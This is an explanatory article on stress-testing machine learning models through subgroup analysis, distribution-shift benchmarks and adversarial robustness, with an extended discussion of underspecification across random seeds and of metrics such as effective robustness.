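# Combined stress testing of machine learning models with distribution shift, subgroup analysis and adversarial inputs

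## What does a combined stress test measure that average accuracy does not?

A combined stress test measures a machine learning model's accuracy on ordinary examples, on data from a different source than its training data, and on inputs designed to make it fail. It also compares the model's accuracy across separate groups within the data. All the tests use the same trained model, and their results are presented side by side.

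The simplest model to test is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the correct ones on a large collection of labelled examples, the training data. A program could do well on those examples by memorising them, so developers measure accuracy on examples held back from training, the ordinary test set. These come from the same distribution as the training data, usually because developers split one collection at random. The literature calls this an iid test set, for "independent and identically distributed". Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier labels correctly, with each example counting equally.

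### How a small group vanishes in the average

Aggregate accuracy on the ordinary test set estimates how often the classifier will be right on future examples, provided they arrive in the same mixture. The mixture matters because a population has parts. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the expected loss over a population as a weighted average of the losses in its groups, assuming that the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the same identity holds for accuracy:

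$$A = \sum_{g} \gamma_g A_g$$

Aggregate accuracy is the weighted sum $A = \sum_g \gamma_g A_g$, where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the examples, with the shares adding up to 1. If a group makes up 5% of the examples, a 20-point fall in its accuracy lowers $A$ by one point. If it makes up 0.5%, even a fall from 100% to 0% accuracy on that group lowers $A$ by only half a point.

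Take a test set of 10,000 images, of which 9,500 belong to a majority group and 500 to a minority group, and two models with these results:

| | Majority (9,500) | Minority (500) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% (9,120 correct) | 60% (300 correct) | 94.2% (9,420 correct) |
| Model B | 94% (8,930 correct) | 98% (490 correct) | 94.2% (9,420 correct) |

Each model makes 580 mistakes. Model A makes 200 of them on the minority, where it gets 40% of images wrong, while model B makes 10 there. Model A is two points more accurate on the majority and 38 points less accurate on the minority. These differences cancel out because each is worth 1.9 points of total accuracy, so aggregate accuracy gives no reason to choose one model over the other.

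Other metrics computed from the same predictions distinguish the two models. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 60% for model A and 94% for model B (whose weaker group is the majority). *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) also defines group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which is 78% for model A and 96% for model B.

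Whether model A is worse depends on what the 500 images show. If they are accidental shots of a lens cap, they probably don't matter, but if they show patients with darker skin, they would matter a great deal to a clinic. Aggregate accuracy does not reflect this difference. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that it treats all examples as equally important and all mistakes as equally serious, so labelling a person as an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. They argue that a system with 99% accuracy can still have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

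If $\gamma_g$ is zero, the test set contains nobody from group $g$, so re-weighting its examples cannot reveal the model's errors on that group, and the tester needs different data.

### What each probe changes

The three additional tests differ in what the tester changes. A subgroup test keeps the same examples, labels and model answers, and changes only how much each example counts toward the score. The tester needs to know which group each example belongs to, but does not need to run the model again. A distribution shift test uses examples from a new source, such as another hospital or a later year. Its score is usually still an average in which every example counts equally, so it can hide poor performance on a group just as the ordinary score can.

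An adversarial test starts from each test example and searches for an alteration that makes the model fail. A threat model limits the search by specifying which alterations the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the model still gets right under the worst alteration within those limits. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) compares two hypothetical classifiers. The first is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy drops faster as the permitted alterations grow and eventually falls below the second's, so a buyer who expects attacks might prefer the second.

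The table below compares these measures using notation from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). $E$ is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, $p$ is the distribution behind the training data, $q$ is a distribution of corrupted images, and $d(x, E)$ is the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest error. The last two rows come from that paper, and the first two use the same notation.

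| Quantity | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary test set | $P_{x \sim p}[x \notin E]$ |
| Accuracy on subgroup $g$ | $P_{x \sim p}[x \notin E \mid x \in g]$ |
| Accuracy under shift | $P_{x \sim q}[x \notin E]$ |
| Robust accuracy within distance $\epsilon$ | $P_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \epsilon]$ |

In the first three rows, the tester draws an input and checks whether it lies in $E$. In the last row, the tester looks for any member of $E$ near the input, which can give a very different result for the same model. Ford and colleagues work out an example with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two labels is a flat plane. Its inputs are small colour images made of 3,072 numbers, and the tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. A typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the original. If the classifier gets 99% of such copies right,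 the nearest image it gets wrong is only about 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random sampling would almost never find that image, because it lies in one particular direction out of thousands.

Subgroup tests and shift tests are less distinct than they look in the table. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, describe a procedure that fits many existing benchmarks. The designer takes some extra information about each example, chooses a rule that marks certain examples as unusual, and restricts the test set to those. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, the rule picks out birds on the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, it picks out pictures from camera traps that do not appear in the training data. The designer can also remove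 the unusual examples from the training data. Much of the difference between the two tests comes from this optional step, because the unusual examples are a rare subgroup if the model saw a few of them in training and a shift if it saw none.

ImageNet-A, another benchmark that Madras and Zemel fit into the recipe, resembles the adversarial probe. Its designers searched for failures by keeping photographs on which existing classifiers gave the correct label a very low probability, but they used natural photographs and did not alter them.

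### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used classification of stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. Two of the three correspond directly to probes in a combined stress test.

A stratified evaluation is a subgroup test. The tester splits the ordinary test set by the value of an attribute and compares the model's performance across the resulting strata. The attribute can be social, such as skin type, or it can be the topic of a text or the difficulty of an example. A shifted evaluation is a distribution shift test. The tester defines a distribution $P'$ that differs from the training distribution $P$ and measures average performance on examples from $P'$. D'Amour and colleagues list several ways to create $P'$. The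 tester can apply the same kind of transformation to every test image, as ImageNet-C does with noise, change how examples are collected, or change the instrument that records them.

Contrastive evaluations work on single examples. The tester applies a fixed list of edits to a base input and compares the model's answers across the original and edited versions. A single edit produces a matched pair, and the tester knows how the two answers should relate. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon should not change the model's judgement of whether the sentence is abusive. The tester can detect this error without knowing the correct label, because the check only compares the two answers.

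A tester can score a noisy test set as a shifted evaluation or a contrastive one. Suppose the noise makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy is the same as on the clean set, so the shifted evaluation shows no effect, but the contrastive evaluation shows 100 changed answers. D'Amour and colleagues want tests at the level of individual examples because averages can hide finer patterns like this.

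Contrastive and adversarial tests both alter individual inputs, but they choose the edits differently. In a contrastive test the edits are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker tries many edits, uses what they learn about the model to choose the next one, and keeps whichever does the most harm. A model can therefore give consistent answers on every matched pair and still fail under attack. A contrastive test could be made adversarial by including every edit the threat model allows and counting a set of edited inputs as a failure if the model fails on any of them. That list would be too long to test in full, which is why attackers search. Contrastive tests also cover faults that an ordinary attack misses. Some edits *should* change the answer, such as inserting "not" into a film review, and a model whose answer stays the same has a fault that a search for harmful but meaning-preserving changes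 would not reveal.

### A stress test checks a contract

Each of these is a stress test because it checks a stated requirement that the ordinary test set does not check. D'Amour and colleagues call the requirement a contract, a term they take from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020). Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model always means trusting it to do something in particular, and that people who discuss such trust should say what that is.

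On this view, the ordinary test set also checks a contract, but a narrow one that covers only the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The people who build a model usually want more than this. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe two medical examples. A model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina should also work on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A model that recognises skin conditions should work about equally well across skin types. When the team retrained each model, changing only the random seed, the ordinary test score hardly changed, but the results on these additional requirements did.

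A contract must be specific enough that an observation could show it to be false. "The model reaches at least 90% accuracy on each of the two groups" meets this requirement, while "The model is fair" is too vague. In the figures above, both models have 94.2% overall accuracy, but model A violates the 90% contract and model B meets it. A clear failure on a sound test is enough to show that a model violates its contract, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model meets it, because it covers only the examples in the test or, for an attack, only the alterations that the search tried.

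The value of passing a test depends on three assumptions that Jacovi and colleagues spell out. The test data must represent the intended cases and have correct labels. Conditions after the test must stay close to those in the data. Finally, a good score must imply that the model can keep the contract. The last assumption looks the most fragile. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, and Jacovi and colleagues note that none covers the whole social requirement.

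Suppose a model is required to recognise aeroplanes in unusual surroundings. Madras and Zemel define "unusual" in two ways, using a public collection of everyday photographs. One rule selects pictures that lack the large objects which normally accompany an aeroplane, such as a photograph of a cabin interior, where no sky is visible. The other selects pictures whose captions differ from those of typical aeroplane pictures, such as a scene with plenty of sky in which the rest is odd. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce different test sets, on which different training methods can perform best.

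### Three separate origins

Subgroup analysis is the oldest of the three lines of research and began with exams for people. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low for members of a subgroup. Research on distribution shift has roots in statistics, where work from around 2000 on "covariate shift", summarised in *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), dealt with inputs whose distribution changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. Adversarial research comes from computer security. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter, ten years before similar results on deep networks made the subject famous. These communities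 worried about different problems (discrimination, unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks), and their mathematics was hard to combine. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, blames incompatible formalisms for the lack of direct comparison, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) contrasts the precise definition of adversarial robustness with the much vaguer notion of robustness to shift. Habit probably also played a part. Ford and colleagues observed in 2019 that people who proposed defences against attacks rarely measured performance on corrupted images, although the two problems were closely related. In 2021 Rostamzadeh and colleagues still found fairness and robustness tests largely disconnected, and according to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), most studies of shift have tested one shift at a time.

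## Why can models with equal accuracy behave differently under stress?

A program that trains a neural network picks random starting values for the network's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), shuffles the examples, and often flips or crops images at random. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so training again on the same data with a different seed produces a different network. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on the ordinary test set but behave differently elsewhere.

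Almost any small disturbance to training has the same effect as changing the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both networks in a pair had the same seed, but he multiplied one weight in one of them by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

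### Many solutions to one training problem

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated epidemic. People stay infectious for $D$ days on average, and the disease spreads at a transmission rate $\beta$. In a population of $N$ people, of whom $S$ can still catch the disease, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{S}{N}I - \frac{I}{D}$$

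At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but they predict that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak of the ten-day illness, compared with about 1.5% for the two-day illness. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases, its forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started.

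Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and many settings of those weights fit the data.

A problem is underspecified when a model with the desired behaviour would score just as well on the ordinary test set as other models, but the training procedure may or may not return it. A flaw in the training data is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink does help to predict cancer in the training data, partly because the doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on the ordinary test set, so the models that score best there should all share the defect, whatever their random seed. To remove it, the developer needs different data or some other outside information.

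Retraining helps separate these cases. If identically trained models differ in how badly they fail, the data did not make the worst failures unavoidable. If they all fail alike, the result is harder to interpret because the cause could be the data, the architecture or the training algorithm.

### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification as follows:

1. Train the model several times, changing only a detail that should not matter, usually the random seed.
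2. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal scores on the ordinary test set.
3. Run the same stress tests on every model.
4. Examine how much the stress test scores vary between models.

They check this variation in three ways. First, they compare its size with the variation on the ordinary test set, or with known differences between model types. Second, they compute the rank correlation between ordinary scores and stress test scores, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that the models in step 2 were not really equal, and that a developer could pick the one with the best ordinary score. Third, they look for signs that the differences are systematic, since a model can also do well on a particular set of test examples by luck.

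### Results on images

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million other images, by training them further on ImageNet. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which artificially corrupts ImageNet's test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy on each test and the standard deviation between models in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at the highest intensity.

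| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of ResNet-50's scores is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. BiT is far more accurate on every test, but its scores still vary between seeds, and on the contrast test they vary more than ResNet-50's. Ordinary accuracy did little to predict which models would do well on ImageNet-C. Every confidence interval for the correlation included zero, although with 30 or 50 models these intervals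 are too wide to rule out a weak relationship.

Most of the accuracy loss is nevertheless common to all the models. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and changing the seed shifts a model only a few points around that average. D'Amour and colleagues expect that also varying the learning rate, the optimiser and many other details would reveal more variation, so they regard their method as conservative. That seems plausible, but the seed experiments don't show how much of the 56 points a different choice could recover. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that, for methods that estimate the uncertainty of language models, variance between seeds grows under larger shifts while the overall pattern of degradation stays the same.

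On ObjectNet, the spread in accuracy between models is small but appears to be systematic. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with what they would expect if errors fell at random among the models. The spread was unusually large for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001), whereas on ordinary ImageNet images it was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 and 0.474). BiT models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47), so the ordinary test set was still somewhat informative.

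### Is the variation only noise?

Jordan tested whether a "lucky" random seed produces a better model or only a better score on one finite test set. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each for 64 passes through the training data, and split the test set in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

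He then derived a way to subtract this luck. Let $S$ be a test set of $n$ examples, $\mathrm{err}_S$ a network's error rate on it, and $\mathrm{err}_i$ equal to 1 if the network gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The variances are taken over repeated training runs:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

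The sum on the right is the variance that would arise if a network's errors on different examples were independent. Any variance beyond that means that some networks do better or worse across many examples at once, and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ estimates how much the networks' true error rates vary.

Across 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet and, on two sets that contain many drawings, 0.181 (ImageNet-R) and 0.257 (ImageNet-Sketch). This supports the central claim about underspecification, because the networks were even closer to equal on ordinary data than their scores suggested, but had real differences on shifted data. Those differences were modest. Jordan estimates that 50 training runs would on average contain one pair of networks more than a point apart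 on ImageNet-Sketch, which is far less variation than D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images.

Jordan says the reason for the extra variation under shift is unknown, but he links it to a theory about starting weights. Suppose a feature is always zero in the training data. Training never changes a simple classifier's weight for that feature, so the weight's random starting value affects the answers as soon as the feature appears in a test image. Earlier work by others found this kind of dependence in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and Jordan's results are consistent with it.

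### Medical models

Underspecification also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so a score can use any one of them as a stand-in for its cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but varied much more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135. A score whose stand-ins were chosen by a standard rule performed slightly better than the others on British participants, but no better on non-British participants.

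The retinal model from the previous section was a more realistic case. The team fine-tuned it ten times and measured how well each version ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The results varied more between versions on 287 images from an unseen type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images (p = 0.007). The team also compared predicted risks with actual disease rates for two of the versions, and found almost identical results on the four familiar cameras but clearly different results on the new one.

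The evidence from skin types is weaker. Across ten retrained models, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but scores for small groups are noisy anyway. To account for that noise, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again. Only type IV, with 798 images, had unusually high variation compared with the shuffled groups (p = 0.03). The p-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. If the four tests were independent and the variation were pure noise, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur about 11% of the time. The results, which the team calls exploratory, are mainly a reason to test a larger sample.

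Underspecification can affect decisions about individual patients, as in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network types. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and became more variable. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

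In a preliminary experiment, a version of the kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test set, so the model did not need to rely on the time of day to perform that well. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found something similar with records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Some of their models predicted better survival at certain later stages of cancer than at earlier ones, all else equal. The researchers asked clinicians which factors should only ever raise or only ever lower predicted survival, and added the answers to the models as constraints. This corrected the behaviour without reducing predictive performance.

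### Language and speech models

D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models performed almost equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. The team then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman, and repeated this for many professions. In some models, the gap between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was 0.3. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. That range is about as wide as the 0.31 to 0.55 that an earlier study had found across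 different types of model.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give a reason for caution about such bias scores. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (another word for weights). Gender bias scores varied widely, but they suspect that small or poor-quality benchmarks explain this better than real differences in bias. This could apply to some of the BERT results too. However, D'Amour and colleagues also looked for the largest pattern of disagreement among 20 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model, and its extremes matched stereotypes about professions, which would be surprising if the differences were pure noise.

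Accuracy was mostly stable across the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, with only two clear outliers. Individual answers were less stable. Runs of the same size agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers.

The clearest recent replication comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model containing a 2-billion-parameter language model six times, with different random seeds, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On similar held-out recordings, the models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best model on audiobooks was the worst. Harder speech accounts for only part of this larger spread. The standard deviation was 1.1%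 of the average error rate on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

The seed also changed the gap in error rates between groups of speakers. The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, differed by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error, calculated by resampling the test recordings for one model, was only 1.76 points wide.

More training data and larger models seem to help, but not reliably. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed's effect on most fairness measures shrank relative to that of the design choice they compared it with. Yet going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks made their main fairness measure more variable. In a version with an 8-billion-parameter language model, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller range is hard to compare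 with the result from six seeds.

Some abilities vary in an all-or-nothing way between models trained with different random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, some models succeeded and others failed, with few results in between. They also reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and retrained the models with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some of the half-billion-parameter models could produce valid multiple-choice answers and others could not. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently learned the format from the same mixture, but they also split into two groups when the share of exam questions was lower.

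These experiments provide little evidence about the largest current systems. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because repeating even the fine-tuning stage takes a lot of compute.

### Testing the procedure as well as the model

A stress test result applies only to the model tested. An organisation that plans to deploy one fixed model must therefore test that model, and can't rely on good results from another model trained the same way. If the claim is about a training method, or if the organisation will retrain the model regularly, the tester should stress test models trained with several random seeds and report the spread as well as the average. A retrained version could fail a test that the current one passed, even if its ordinary accuracy is the same.

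The random seed can also affect comparisons between two methods. Ginjala and colleagues measure the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. On their main test, the seed alone could produce a difference of up to 0.30 on this measure between two systems trained once each, though they warn that six runs give only a rough estimate. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, using simulations in which more evidence is needed to call one model better than another when results vary between seeds.

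Fine-tuning several times from one pretrained model takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but it misses any variation from pretraining. In the BERT experiments, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations on the pronoun task, so a tester who used only one of the five runs would have underestimated how much the correlations vary.

A developer with several trained models can also choose the one that does best under stress. As a precaution based on Jordan's split test set, the developer can choose on one set of stress examples and confirm the choice on another. Averaging the models' predictions is a common alternative, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it may do worse than a careful choice because the average includes models that fail.

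Adversarial tests should generate a new attack for each model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. They could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled the error of one such network but barely affected another with different random weights and the same error on unshifted inputs. A tester who reused that shift on the second network would find it robust, even though a different shift could do it just as much damage.

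## How is performance under distribution shift measured?

Measuring a model's performance under distribution shift requires labelled examples that differ from the training data and a fair way to compare the model's score on them with its ordinary test score. Researchers get these examples by altering existing images, collecting new ones, or splitting an existing dataset differently.

### Where shifted data come from

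The easiest method is to corrupt the test images with a program. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs at five severities each, giving 75 altered versions of the test set. The corruptions imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. The original labels still apply, and the tester knows exactly what changed. *SwordBench* (2026) applies the corruptions to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object that the model should recognise.

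Testers can collect new photographs instead of artificially corrupting existing ones, but then they no longer control what changes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's original test set as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the resulting 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2, even though they should have been no harder than the originals. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

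Chance can't explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Years of tuning models on the original test set probably don't explain it either. If tuning had fitted models to those particular images, later models, which had been tuned more, should have improved less on the new images than on the original ones. They improved more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered their original accuracy almost exactly. Small choices in selecting images thus changed accuracy by more than ten points, so a drop on newly collected data partly reflects the collection method.

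Other collections are designed to differ from the training data. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual settings and shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so a fair comparison uses ImageNet accuracy on those classes alone. WILDS contains datasets with shifts from real applications. One of them, FMoW-WILDS, has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and a model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In another, Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Its test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains and scans its samples differently.

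*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) creates a distribution shift without collecting new images. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly splits the original classes in each group between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The task stays the same, all the images come from one source, and the tester knows which kinds are new.

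The grouping took some manual work because the existing hierarchy sorts words by meaning and puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". To check that people could do the task, Santurkar and colleagues showed workers two unnamed groups of training images and asked them to assign new images to one or the other. The workers were only slightly less accurate on the unfamiliar kinds, whereas the models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. However, the workers' task was easier because they chose between two groups at a time, while the models chose between 13 or more.

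### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Each of these tests gives an ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_1$, and a shifted accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$. The absolute drop is $\mathrm{acc}_1 - \mathrm{acc}_2$, and the relative accuracy is $\mathrm{acc}_2/\mathrm{acc}_1$, the share of its ordinary accuracy that the model keeps. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a third measure because more accurate models usually do better under shift too. They fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of ordinary models and use it to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

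$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_2 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

Recht and colleagues fitted such a baseline for ImageNetV2, the straight line $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$, with accuracies in percent. (Taori and colleagues use the same approach on a rescaled axis.) The table applies Recht and colleagues' line to three invented models.

| | Ordinary | Shifted | Absolute drop | Relative accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
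|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 60% | 50% | 10 | 83.3% | 46.4% | +3.6 |
| Model L | 70% | 60.5% | 9.5 | 86.4% | 57.5% | +3.0 |
| Model M | 80% | 68% | 12 | 85.0% | 68.6% | −0.6 |

Shifted accuracy ranks the models M, L, K, and effective robustness ranks them in reverse, K, L, M. Absolute drop ranks them L, K, M, and relative accuracy ranks them L, M, K.

Of these models, M is the best choice for labeling the shifted images because it gets the most right. Effective robustness instead measures whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy, and it can mislead on its own. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points *less* accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much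 a method changes shifted accuracy directly.

The same conflict appears in the official scores for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$, and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

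The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is 100 for AlexNet by definition and 76.7 for the later ResNet-50. A second version subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. By that measure, the newer networks were no better than AlexNet and perhaps slightly worse. They made fewer errors on corrupted images because they made fewer errors on all images.

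### The linear relation and its exceptions

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy fairly well. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left (50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy explained by the line.

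| Ordinary data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
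| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For shifts where the fit was tight, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line, as it did with the wildlife photographs.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Suppose that each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

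$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The random push hardly matters when $d$ is large, because a random direction among thousands is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one direction that the classifier uses. The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the classifier would choose the direction deliberately, which is why adversarial robustness can depart from the line.

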